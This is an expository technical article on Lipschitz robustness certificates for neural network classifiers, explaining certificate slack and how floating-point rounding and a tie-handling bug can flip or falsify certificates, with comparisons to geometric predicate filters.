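# Lipschitz robustness certificates with little slack and the numerical errors that flip them

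## What a Lipschitz certificate checks, and what its slack is

A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, will alter the classifier's answer. The program that issues it, the certifier, compares the winning class's lead over each competing class with the largest reduction in that lead that a change of the stated size could cause. If every lead is large enough, the certifier issues the certificate, and whatever remains of the lead is the slack. In exact arithmetic, any positive slack is enough. But computers round almost every number they calculate, so when the slack is close to zero, rounding alone can determine whether an answer passes.

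The classifiers are neural networks that take a list of numbers (say, the brightness of every pixel in an image) and return a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. For many trained networks, changes to an image that are too small to see can give a different class the highest score. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, explains that random noise seldom produces one, but an attacker can find one with little computation.

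They also plot an example in which an ordinary network's winning class led by 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph. A change of about 0.07 to the photograph wiped out that lead. The size of a change here is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values. Another network, built so that its scores respond slowly to the input, kept its answer on the same photograph for every change up to about 0.24. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless one also knows how fast the lead can shrink.

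### The check

For an input x, the margin m_j(x) against class j is the winning class's score minus the score of class j. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change that the certificate is meant to cover. The answer at x is robust if every input x′ within distance ε of x gets the same class. This holds if all the margins stay above zero at every such x′.

Nobody can test every x′, because there are far too many. A Lipschitz constant makes the test unnecessary. It is an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Applied to a margin, it is a number L_j such that moving the input by a distance d never changes m_j by more than L_j × d. The derivation of the check then takes two lines:

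m_j(x′) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j × ‖x′ − x‖

m_j(x′) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j × ε

The first line restates what L_j means, and the second uses the fact that x′ is no further than ε from x. If m_j(x) is greater than L_j × ε for every competing class j, every margin is still positive at x′, so the predicted class is the same. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use this test and proved with a program verifier that their code implements it correctly.

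The inequality is strict to rule out ties. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states a version of the rule with "greater than or equal to", which guarantees only that the margin at x′ is at least zero. If the margin is exactly zero, the top scores tie, and the answer depends on how the program orders equal scores. This distinction makes no difference for most inputs, but it matters when the slack is zero.

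An answer that fails the check may still be robust, because L_j × ε usually overestimates how far the margin can fall. This overestimate is called the check's conservatism. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a 4 for a 9, the check can certify that answer, which guarantees only that the network makes the same mistake on nearby inputs. Researchers therefore usually report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies.

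### Where the constant comes from

Every ordinary feed-forward network has some Lipschitz constant, but training does not give its value. The usual way to get an upper bound is to work layer by layer. Tobler and colleagues set out the argument for the simplest case, a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and every layer but the last then replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU).

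Multiplying two inputs by a matrix W stretches the distance between them by at most the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. ReLU never increases the distance. Many networks also add a fixed vector, the bias, in each layer, but this shifts both points equally and leaves the distance unchanged. The distance between the two signals entering the last layer is therefore at most the original distance times the product of the spectral norms of the preceding layers.

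The last layer needs separate treatment, because what matters there is the difference between two scores. Each score is the product of one row of the last matrix with the incoming signal, so the margin between class i and class j depends on the signal only through the difference of their rows, w_i − w_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin changes by at most the length of that difference times the change in the signal. For a network with n layers and winning class i, this gives

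L_j = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W₍ₙ₋₁₎‖ × ‖w_i − w_j‖

The spectral norms themselves come from an iterative calculation, which has errors of its own.

Slack depends on the method of certification as well as on the network. One coarser method bounds each score separately and assumes that the winner falls and the rival rises by the maximum at once, so the two scores' constants add up. Another takes a single constant for the whole vector of scores and multiplies it by √2, as Brau and colleagues do for the Euclidean norm. Both are valid, but both can add a lot of slack when two rows of the last matrix are alike. Suppose the matrix has just the rows (3, 4) and (3, 3). Their difference is (0, −1), of length 1. Adding the lengths of the two rows gives 9.24 instead, and √2 times the spectral norm of the matrix gives 9.25. These sensitivity bounds are about nine times larger for the same network, which changes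 the verdict on many inputs.

The constant in the formula above is global, meaning it holds for any two inputs. But the derivation only compares x with points within ε of x, so a local constant, valid inside that ball, is enough. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proves his own version of the check for either kind of constant. The true local constant is never larger than the true global one and may be much smaller. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, global constants are "easy to state but often much too loose".

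A certifier must compute a local constant afresh for each input, but it can compute a global constant once and reuse it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, argued that the looseness of a global constant matters less than it seems, provided that training aims to keep the constant small from the start. They proved that if local constants certify a finite set of points for one classifier, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those points and whose global constant certifies them all. They noted that training may not find such a network, and that even if it does, the layer-by-layer product may overestimate the network's true global constant.

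### Slack in two units

For each competing class j, the slack in output units is m_j(x) − L_j × ε, and the slack for the answer as a whole is the smallest of these values. Dividing by L_j converts a class's slack to radius units, m_j(x)/L_j − ε. The smallest m_j(x)/L_j over the competing classes is the certified radius, the perturbation bound at which the slack reaches zero. The overall slack in radius units is therefore the certified radius minus the requested ε.

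Suppose a classifier scores class A at 5.0, B at 3.2 and C at 0.5, and ε is 0.3.

| Competing class | Margin | L | L × ε | Slack, output units | Margin / L | Slack, radius units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C | 4.5 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

The answer passes. Its slack in output units is 0.6, and class B sets that figure. Its slack in radius units is 0.075, and there class C is the binding one, although C came last, because the margin against C can fall three times as fast. The two measures always agree on whether an answer passes, since dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. They need not agree on which rival comes closest to spoiling the certificate, or on which of two inputs is the nearer miss. (With one constant for all the classes the complication disappears, and the runner-up always decides.)

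Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 also multiplies the scores, margins and row differences by 100, so each L grows by the same factor. The network's answers and certified radii stay the same, as does its slack of 0.075 in radius units, but its slack in output units rises from 0.6 to 60. A slack of 0.01 in output units therefore means little unless the reader knows L, or at least the general size of the scores.

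Output units are still useful because errors in a score are measured in them and can be compared directly with the slack. Radius units are better for comparing networks or for judging a result against the ε of the application. The distinction matters little in networks whose design fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1, which is the most common choice in the literature according to Brau and colleagues, because under the √2 rule the two measures then differ only by a factor of √2.

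### Where such certificates come from and who uses them

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied layer norms in 2014, in one of the first studies of adversarial examples in deep networks, but the resulting bounds were so large that they certified almost nothing. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the bounds in training. Their procedure adds √2 × L × c to every score except the correct one, where c is the desired radius, so the network does well only if the correct score exceeds the others by that margin. They also gave the version of the check that uses row differences.

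Leino and colleagues then built the check into the network as an extra class, meaning "not certified". Its score is the highest that any competing class could reach if the input moved by ε and the winning class lost as much as it could. If the extra class scores highest, the network gives no prediction. The winning class's lead over the extra class equals the slack in output units, so ordinary training with the extra class included increases the slack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network reached 63% verified robust accuracy at ε = 1.58. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took under half a second. Randomized smoothing, which runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each input and gives a guarantee only with high probability, took more than ten hours on the same set.

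Speed is still the main advantage of Lipschitz certificates in 2026. Murray's certifier has processed a test set of 500,000 inputs from HIGGS, a tabular dataset, at milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained much larger networks, with one to two billion parameters, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. Its best verified robust accuracy there was 41.2% at ε = 36/255 and 22.4% at ε = 1, from two separately trained networks. Training used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps even fewer digits than float16.

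Other researchers have extended the method to image segmentation and to text, where the perturbation bound is a number of edits to the input tokens. It has not reached the transformer networks behind today's chatbots. Attention, the central component of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of image networks.

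### Rounding, and the two places where it enters

Everything so far holds for real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer stores a number in floating point, as a fixed count of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In the 32-bit format float32, the gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1 and 1/16 near one million.

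The IEEE 754 standard governs this arithmetic on nearly all modern processors. As Higham (2020), in *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic*, describes it, each basic operation must return the result that one would get by calculating exactly and then rounding to the format. Under the default mode the rounding goes to the nearest number available. Leaving aside results too large or too small for the format, the computed value of an operation is therefore

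(exact value) × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

where u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. For float16 it is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. For float32 it is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and for float64 it is 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Because u is a relative error, the absolute error grows with the number being rounded. This can be a problem for margins, which are often small differences between larger scores. In float16, neighbouring numbers around 10 are 1/128 apart, so scores of 10.000 and 10.003 both round to 10, and the margin of 0.003 becomes zero. Here each score is rounded only once, but a network performs thousands or millions of operations to compute a score, and each can add an error.

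Murray distinguishes two places where rounding affects a certificate. One is the certifier's own calculation. The certifier computes the spectral norms, multiplies them together and by ε, and compares the product with a margin. If it does this in floating point, the L it uses may be lower than the true bound. Careful programming can deal with this. Tobler and colleagues do the whole calculation in exact rational arithmetic, so their comparison involves no rounding.

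Rounding errors also enter when the network runs. They affect both the scores the certifier receives for x and the scores the network would produce for each x′ the certificate is supposed to cover. The derivation above does not account for either. Its first line relies on the Lipschitz property, and Murray points out that a network executed in floating point does not have this property, because its scores change in steps whose height does not shrink as the inputs on either side get closer together. An exact certifier's guarantee therefore holds for the network in real arithmetic, but the network that actually runs computes a slightly different function, which may give a different answer somewhere within ε of an input with almost no slack.

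## When a numerical error is large enough to flip the verdict

The verdict of a Lipschitz check depends only on the sign of the slack, so a numerical error flips the verdict only if it moves the computed slack across zero. To do so, the error must push the slack toward zero and be larger in magnitude than the exact slack. A tiny error can therefore flip the verdict if the slack is small enough, and a large error won't always flip it.

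### The exact conditions

Take one competing class, with margin m, margin Lipschitz constant L and slack s = m − Lε, all as exact arithmetic would give them. A program that computes in floating point has m + δm in place of m, and L + δL in place of L. It then multiplies its constant by ε and rounds the product, which adds an error ρ of at most u times the product. The computed slack is

s + δm − ε × δL − ρ

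Write e for the last three terms together, so that the computed slack is s + e. The strict check goes wrong in two cases:

- It passes wrongly if s ≤ 0 and e > −s.
- It fails wrongly if s > 0 and e ≤ −s.

An error can cause a wrong pass if it raises the margin or lowers the constant, and a wrong failure if it does the opposite. If a program can guarantee that its L is never too low, the term with δL can only cause wrong failures. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues guarantees this and also multiplies exactly, so ρ is zero, and only an error in the margin can make it pass an input that it should have refused.

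If |e| is proven to be at most E, every input with slack above E correctly passes, and every input with slack of −E or less correctly fails. Only inputs with slack between those values can get the wrong verdict.

A wrong failure only withholds a valid certificate, while a wrong pass gives a guarantee that the proof doesn't support. That guarantee may still be true, because L × ε usually overestimates how far the margin can fall.

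When there are several competing classes, the answer passes only if every class passes. An error in just one class can therefore cause a wrong failure, while a wrong pass requires errors to flip every class that should have failed. If errors are equally likely to go either way, a network with many classes close to the threshold is more prone to wrong failures than to wrong passes.

The final comparison adds no error, because a processor compares two floating-point numbers exactly. A program that instead subtracts L × ε from the margin and checks the sign of the result also gets the sign right under the IEEE 754 default, which represents extremely small differences as "subnormal" numbers. However, Murray found that the machine-learning framework TensorFlow replaces subnormal numbers with zero when it computes in float32. A positive difference that small would then become zero, and the strict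 check would fail.

The perturbation bound may also need rounding. The number 0.3 has no finite binary expansion, and the nearest float32 number is about 0.300000012. A program given ε = 0.3 in float32 therefore checks a slightly larger bound than the user asked for, which is harmless. But 0.7 rounds down, so the program checks a slightly smaller bound. Rounding ε changes the slack by L times the change in ε, and this amount belongs in e with the other numerical errors.

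### Cancellation

Rounding errors are relative, so the natural question is how a relative error in the margin affects the slack. If the computed margin is wrong by a fraction η, then δm is η × m, and the slack is wrong by the fraction

η × m/s

The ratio m/s is the magnification. A relative error in L is magnified almost as much, by Lε/s, which equals m/s − 1. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, their shared leading digits cancel, and the errors in their last digits become a large part of the result.

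Most certificates involve little magnification. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, class B had a margin of 1.8 and a slack of 0.6, which gives a magnification of 3. Class C had a margin of 4.5 and a slack of 0.9, which gives a magnification of 5. An error in C's margin would have to reach a fifth of that margin to flip the verdict.

Now suppose that m = 0.300001, L = 1 and ε = 0.3. The slack is 0.000001, or 10⁻⁶, and the magnification is about 300,000. Rounding the margin once, to the nearest number in the format, can then have these effects:

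| Format | Unit roundoff | Largest relative change in the slack | Verdict of the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000000003% | passes |
| float32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 2% | passes |
| float16 | 0.0005 | about 15,000% | fails |

In float32, numbers near 0.3 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. After the margin and ε are each rounded to the nearest float32 number, they are 33 steps apart, so the computed slack is 9.83 × 10⁻⁷. This is less than 2% below the true value, so the rounding doesn't change the verdict. An error of 56 unit roundoffs in the margin would flip it. That is a small error for a number computed by a neural network, since in the worst case a single sum of 128 products can be wrong by about 128 unit roundoffs of the sum of the products' absolute values.

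In float16, numbers near 0.3 are 1/4096 apart, so a margin of 0.300001 and the threshold of 0.3 both round to 1229/4096, about 0.30005. A strict check ("greater than") then rejects the input, and a non-strict check ("greater than or equal to") passes it. Passing it is correct, but the non-strict check would also wrongly pass a margin of 0.299999, which rounds to the same number but has negative slack. Every margin between about 0.29993 and 0.30017 rounds to this number. A strict check rejects them all, so it is the safer choice when L and the margin are otherwise accurate.

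The margin is the difference of two scores, not a single number rounded once as the example assumed, so cancellation can occur twice. Suppose the scores are 10.3 and 9.999999, which gives the same margin of 0.300001. Near 10, float32 numbers are almost 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding the two scores can shift their difference by up to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 95% of the slack instead of 2%. (For these two particular scores, the shift is 14%.) The subtraction itself is exact here, so the error comes entirely from rounding the scores. Whether rounding can flip the verdict therefore depends on how large the scores are relative to the slack, and slack that far exceeds the margin's own rounding error may barely exceed that of the scores.

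Rescaling the scores changes none of this, because it multiplies the margin and the slack by the same factor. The ratio m/s equals the certified radius for that class divided by the amount by which that radius exceeds ε. For example, a certified radius of 0.300001 at a requested ε of 0.3 gives a magnification of about 300,000.

### Inputs with almost no slack always exist

With a global Lipschitz constant, even a well-trained network has some inputs with a slack as small as 10⁻⁶, unless the certifier gives every input the same verdict.

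Take an input a that the certifier certifies as class i, and an input b that it does not certify. Join them by any path, for example the straight line on which one image fades into the other. At each point x of the path, let s_i(x) be the smallest value, over the competing classes j, of

(score of i) − (score of j) − L_j × ε

This quantity is the slack at a, where it is positive. At b it is zero or negative. If the network still outputs i at b, the check failed there, so at least one class has no positive slack. If the network outputs another class, the score of i minus the score of that class is already zero or less.

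In exact arithmetic, each score changes continuously along the path and the constants L_j stay fixed, so s_i also changes continuously. As it falls from a positive number to zero or below, it passes through every value in between. So some input on the path has a slack of exactly 10⁻⁶, another has 10⁻¹², and so on. All of these inputs are certified in exact arithmetic, because the network predicts i and the check passes wherever s_i is positive.

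How hard it is to reach these inputs depends on how fast the slack can change. If L is the largest of the constants, moving the input by a distance d changes s_i by at most L × d. The input must therefore move at least 10⁻⁶/L for the slack to fall from 10⁻⁶ to zero. The low-slack inputs form a thin layer around the certified region, and every path out of the region crosses it.

Real inputs are digital, so they form a grid rather than a continuum. Still, for images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, each stored in float32, every point on the path is within about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of such an image. Some float32 image must therefore have a positive slack below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ × L. For images with only 256 brightness levels per pixel, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.11 × L, which is too large to be worrying. There are so many of these images that some may well have far smaller slacks, but continuity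 doesn't prove it.

The argument also requires the Lipschitz constant to vary continuously with the input. A local constant depends on the region around the input, and for a ReLU network it can change abruptly when that region reaches a part of the input space where the network behaves differently. The slack could then skip from positive to negative without coming near zero. These jumps don't remove the problem for certification in general, because Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, proved a version of the result that uses no Lipschitz constant. They considered the smallest margin within the perturbation bound of an input, which is what a perfect verifier would compute and is also continuous. If a network is robust at some input of a class and doesn't assign that class to every input, there are inputs where even a perfect verifier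 would find a smallest margin that is positive but arbitrarily close to zero.

### How many ordinary inputs are exposed

That such inputs exist says little about how often they turn up. Published accuracy figures allow an estimate. Brau and colleagues write verified robust accuracy at a given ε as the probability that a test input's margin for the correct class exceeds the threshold. If one plots this accuracy against ε, each small step to the right loses exactly the inputs whose certified radius lies within that step. The steepness of the curve at ε is therefore the density of correctly classified inputs whose certified radius is close to ε, and

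share of inputs exposed ≈ slope of the curve × error in the radius

A small relative error in the margin or in L produces about the same relative error in the radius.

Hu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 64 million parameters whose published verified robust accuracy is 71.2% at radius ε = 36/255, 59.2% at 72/255 and 45.9% at 108/255. From the smallest radius to the largest, accuracy falls by 25.3 percentage points, or about 90 points per unit of radius. The rate is 85 in the first half of that range and 94 in the second, so treating the curve as a straight line is reasonable.

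At the midpoint, a relative error η shifts the radius by 0.282 × η. The share of inputs exposed on one side of the threshold is then 0.90 × 0.282 × η, or about a quarter of η. For the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set this comes to:

| Relative error in the radius | Comparable to | Images exposed, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁸ | one float32 rounding of the margin | 0.00015 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 170 float32 unit roundoffs | 0.025 |
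| 0.0005 | one float16 rounding | 1.2 |
| 0.004 | one bfloat16 rounding | 10 |

An error that makes the radius too large can wrongly pass inputs just below the threshold, and one that makes it too small can wrongly fail inputs just above it. If the sign of the error is unknown, twice as many images are at risk. In float32, rounding the margin once should put only about one verdict at risk in tens of millions of images. In the 16-bit formats, it puts a few at risk in an ordinary test set. This matters because Hu and colleagues now train in bfloat16, although their choice doesn't settle which format a certifier should use.

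The estimate depends only modestly on the network. Across the ten CIFAR-10 networks that Hu and colleagues list, accuracy falls by 15 to 31 points between the same two radii, so the most exposed network is about twice as exposed as the least.

A small difference in L changes a few verdicts in practice. Tobler and colleagues ran their exact certifier on three networks and compared its results with estimates from Leino and colleagues' program, which approximates L in floating point. The exact certifier certified 0.02 percentage points fewer images on MNIST, 0.05 fewer on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.30 fewer on CIFAR-10. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the net differences are 2, 5 and 30 images.

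The estimate is rough, and the true number of exposed verdicts is likely to be somewhat higher, because verified robust accuracy counts only correct answers and certifiers also certify wrong ones. On Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 46.1% of the answers were certified, but only 36.0% were both certified and correct.

The other, more serious reason is that the estimate assumes certified radii are spread smoothly, and accuracies at three radii cannot show whether many inputs cluster in a very narrow band. Training might produce such a cluster. One common training objective, as Brau and colleagues describe it, penalises a margin below the threshold for a chosen radius but gives no further reward once the margin reaches it, which could leave many inputs just past the threshold. Developers often train at a larger radius than they certify, which would put any such cluster well past the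 certification threshold. Tobler and colleagues, for example, trained their MNIST network for 0.45 and certified it at 0.3. Someone who certifies at exactly the training radius has less reason to rely on the straight-line estimate. In that case it is better to count the inputs near the threshold directly, which is easy because the certifier already computes every slack.

### An adversary who chooses the input

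All of these figures apply only when inputs are chosen independently of the certifier. An adversary who can choose the inputs can search for the rare ones where a numerical error flips the verdict.

The continuity argument also gives a way to find a certified image with little slack. The search starts with a certified image and an uncertified one, and checks the image halfway between them. That image replaces the certified one if it passes and the uncertified one if it fails, so each check halves the distance between the pair. If the images start 10 units apart and L is 1, then after 24 checks they are less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and the slack of the certified one is below 10⁻⁶ in exact arithmetic. At milliseconds per check, this takes a fraction of a second. Jia and Rinard used a similar search, over brightness, against a different type of verifier, and Murray's search by halving found real counterexamples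 to Lipschitz certificates.

Ties between scores are an even clearer case. A programmer could easily overlook them, because natural images almost never give two classes exactly the same score. Tobler and colleagues found this oversight in Leino and colleagues' program. When it computed the score of the extra "not certified" class, the program should have excluded only the winning class, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's. It therefore ignored any competitor that tied with the winner, even though a tie leaves no margin. If all the scores were equal, no competitor remained, and the program certified the answer for every ε.

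Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a toy network with one input number and two classes, whose answer changes at zero. When the input is exactly zero, both scores are zero, and an arbitrarily small change can alter the answer. The extra class should have won with a score of 1.8 × ε, but the program gave it a score of minus infinity. They then showed that an attacker who knows the weights of a full-size network can use gradient descent to search for an input that makes all the scores zero. This worked for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The fault was a programming error, not a rounding error, but coarse rounding makes ties more common.

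The share of exposed inputs is thus the right measure for judging how far to trust a published accuracy figure, but not for assessing a system that acts on individual certificates and accepts inputs from strangers, because low-slack inputs take almost no effort to find.

### The same problem in computational geometry

Geometry programs have faced this difficulty for decades. Many must decide which side of a line a point is on. They compute a determinant, the difference of two products of coordinates, and check its sign. The point is to the left of the line if the determinant is positive, to the right if it is negative, and on the line if it is zero. When the point is near the line, the two products almost cancel, and rounding can produce the wrong sign.

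Numerical errors can produce contradictory results. In *Fast Floating-Point Filters for Robust Predicates*, Bartels, Fisikopoulos and Weiser (2022) tested a point that lay inside one of two triangles, very close to their shared edge. When they compiled the program for one type of processor, it placed the point outside each triangle but inside the two combined. The same program compiled for another type placed the point on the boundary of both.

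The standard remedy is a floating-point filter. The program computes the determinant and a bound on its rounding error in ordinary arithmetic. If the determinant's absolute value is at least as large as the bound, the program accepts the sign. Otherwise it reports "uncertain" and repeats the calculation in slower exact arithmetic. In one widely used filter, the bound is about three unit roundoffs times the sum of the absolute values of the two products that are subtracted to form the determinant. These products correspond to m and L × ε in a Lipschitz check. The error grows with the size of the numbers being subtracted, even when their difference is small.

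Some filters use a single error bound for all inputs. For testing whether a point lies inside a sphere, with coordinates between −1 and 1 in float64, *Further Results on Arithmetic Filters for Geometric Predicates* derives a bound of 129 × 2⁻⁵¹, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Other filters compute the bound from the input, which takes slightly longer but leaves fewer cases uncertain. A filter can still fail when the determinant equals its error bound. Bartels and colleagues give an example of three points that don't lie on a line but have coordinates so small that both values underflow to zero. Because the filter accepts any determinant whose magnitude is at least as large as the bound, it wrongly classifies the points as collinear.

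Devillers and Preparata (2018), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Power of Arithmetic Filters*, asked how often a filter would be uncertain on random input. For the side-of-a-line test, with points drawn evenly from a disc of radius 1, the chance that the determinant is smaller than a small threshold V is about 2.5 × V. This has the same form as the estimate for certificates, a density multiplied by an error. But the rule fails for the inside-a-sphere test, where the numbers in the determinant depend on one another. In one dimension, the chance is proportional to the cube root of V, so it is of the order of 10⁻⁴ when V is 10⁻¹². This is a good reason to check how certified radii are distributed near ε before relying on the slope.

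A certifier needs to guard only against wrong passes, because it can reject every uncertain case and lose only some certificates. A geometry program lacks this option. Calling a point "left" when it is on the right is as bad as the opposite mistake, so the program must resolve its uncertain cases.

Recomputing a doubtful slack exactly removes the flipped verdict, but the certificate can still be false because the neural network itself runs in floating point. This problem doesn't arise in geometry, where the exact sign is the right answer by definition, so exact arithmetic settles every doubtful case.

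## How the tightness of the Lipschitz constant affects fragility

A flipped verdict can occur without a false certificate, and vice versa. A certificate is false when the network that actually runs assigns a different class to some input within ε of the certified one. If the Lipschitz constant is loose, an input that narrowly fails the check can still be comfortably robust, so wrongly passing it need not produce a false certificate. If the constant is tight, such an input may well have an adversarial example at a distance of about ε, so a wrong pass is much more likely to produce a false certificate.

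Two inputs both have L = 1 and ε = 0.3. The first has a margin of 0.299999, which a non-strict check in float16 wrongly passes. If the margin near this input never falls faster than 0.5 per unit of distance, it stays above 0.149 throughout the region, and the certificate is true unless the network's own rounding errors are about that large. The second input has a margin of 0.3000001 and passes correctly. If its margin falls at the full rate of 1 in some direction, the exact margin at the worst x′ is only 10⁻⁷, and a rounding error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ there can change the class. If it does, the certificate is false even though rounding did not flip the check's verdict.

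### What a counterexample must overcome

Write m(x) for the exact margin against one competing class and r(x) for the rounding error in it, so that the running network's margin is m(x) + r(x). Assume for now that L is a valid constant and that the certifier makes no rounding errors of its own. The certifier then computes the slack

S = m(x) + r(x) − Lε

For any x′ within ε of x, the conservatism is

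C = Lε − (m(x) − m(x′))

In the sum S + C, the Lε terms cancel and so do the m(x) terms, which leaves m(x′) + r(x). The running network's margin at x′ is m(x′) + r(x′), and this equals

S + C − (r(x) − r(x′))

The class at x′ can differ only if this number is zero or negative for some competing class. So x′ refutes the certificate only if

r(x) − r(x′) ≥ S + C

Murray states the same condition in words. The rounding errors in the two margins must together add up to more than the slack plus the conservatism. An error that raises both margins equally does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they raise the margin at x, which helps the input pass, and lower the margin at x′.

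Since x′ is within ε of x, the exact margin can fall or rise by at most Lε between them, so the conservatism C lies between 0 and 2Lε. It is 0 if the margin falls at the full rate L all the way to x′, and 2Lε if the margin rises at that rate all the way.

Both limits shrink to zero with ε, but rounding errors do not. Jia and Rinard showed this by changing one pixel value in a certified image by up to 10⁻⁶ and plotting the change in the network's scores. The scores varied irregularly, although no ReLU had switched on or off. Two almost identical inputs can therefore have quite different rounding errors, even though there is almost no conservatism between them. Murray's counterexamples on ordinary float32 networks are of this kind, with perturbation bounds of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

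Certificates are usually more conservative at larger perturbation bounds ε. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested this on networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and reports that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack seemed to widen as ε grew. Part of that gap may come from the attacks, which can miss adversarial examples.

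### What a tighter constant changes

The sum S + C does not depend on L, so for a given pair x and x′, tightening the constant turns conservatism into slack without changing the total. Suppose the margin near some inputs actually falls at a rate of 1 in the worst direction, and ε is 0.3. The middle columns below show the values for one such input, with a margin of 0.7 and no rounding error at x, paired with its worst x′.

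| L | Margin needed to pass | Slack | Conservatism | Sum | Least margin that passing guarantees at the worst x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | above 0.3 |
| 1.01 | above 0.303 | 0.397 | 0.003 | 0.4 | above 0.003 |
| 1 | above 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | above 0 |

All three constants certify the input, and its margin at the worst x′ is 0.4 in each case. A tighter constant doesn't make an existing certificate more fragile. It certifies additional inputs, with margins between 0.3 and 0.6, and some of these have so little margin left at the worst x′ that a rounding error can invalidate their certificates. The looser constant would not have certified them, or many other inputs that are safe.

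This also gives a way to work out how tight a constant must be before false certificates become possible. Let K be the smallest Lipschitz constant that is valid within ε of x. The margin can then fall by at most K × ε, so the conservatism is at least (L − K) × ε. A certified input has positive slack, so a false certificate requires

r(x) − r(x′) > (L − K) × ε

Suppose L is 1 and the errors in the two margins can differ by up to 10⁻⁶, a plausible figure for a small float32 network. At ε = 0.141, the bound at which Tobler and colleagues certified CIFAR-10, a false certificate is then possible only if L is no more than about 7 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0007%, above K, the maximum rate at which the margin can really change. Float16's unit roundoff is 8,192 times larger than float32's. If the errors grow in proportion, this limit rises to about 6%.

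Using a deliberately loose Lipschitz constant to guard against rounding errors would make the certifier reject many safe inputs, and, as Murray points out, no constant is large enough to absorb those errors at every ε.

### The linear classifier, where nothing is left over

The Lipschitz certificate for a binary linear classifier has no slack. The classifier computes w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the result. Its margin is |w·x + b|, and a step straight toward the decision boundary reduces the margin by exactly ‖w‖ per unit of distance. The certified radius, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, is therefore the exact distance to the boundary. If rounding makes the computed radius even slightly too large, the certificate covers points on the other side. The certificate is false if one of those points is a floating-point input that the classifier, when run in floating-point arithmetic, assigns to the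 other class.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for such inputs. They set ε equal to the computed radius, which makes the slack zero apart from rounding. They took a step of that length toward the boundary and tried many slight variations of it, moving each coordinate by at most two floating-point numbers. An attack succeeded if the classifier's answer changed and the length of the perturbation did not exceed the computed radius.

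For each number of inputs from 1 to 100, they drew 10,000 random classifiers and attacked one random input on each. Weights, biases and inputs all lay between −1 and 1. The success rate rose with the number of inputs, then levelled off at about 50% when they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and at about 5% when they used interval arithmetic, which gives a proven upper limit on the length. In exact arithmetic, both rates would be zero.

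The 50% ceiling arises because rounding was about as likely to increase the computed radius as to decrease it, and with an exact certificate an attacker can exploit almost any increase. Jin and colleagues estimated the true radius with interval arithmetic and found that the computed radius was too large in about half the trials, with errors of the order of 10⁻¹⁵.

The 5% figure is better evidence of false certificates than the higher figure. If the program also rounds the perturbation's length, some perturbations counted as successful may actually be longer than the radius, so the certificate never covered them. The higher figure still matters to anyone who checks distances with ordinary numerical software, because that software would report a violation.

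On real data the stricter rate was much lower. Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, and attacked about 2,000 test images on each. With rounded lengths, the attack worked on at least one image for 44 of the 45 classifiers, and on 23.24% of the images for the classifier that separates 1 from 5. With rigorous lengths, it worked for 11 classifiers, and on at most 0.16% of the images for any one of them. The published rates imply a total of roughly 15 images out of about 90,000. In one example with rounded lengths and pixel values from 0 to 255, the adversarial perturbation measured 333.6087764918924, just below the certified radius of 333.6087764918925.

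All these attacks happened at almost zero slack. When ε is fixed in advance, few ordinary inputs have so little slack. But some programs report a certified radius for each input instead of a yes or no. Anyone who relies on the full radius has no slack on any input, which is what Jin and colleagues exploited.

Neural networks can also come close to this limiting case. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, binary networks designed so that the steepest slope of the score is exactly 1 near the boundary. There the certified radius again equals the true distance to the nearest boundary point, so the certificate has no slack.

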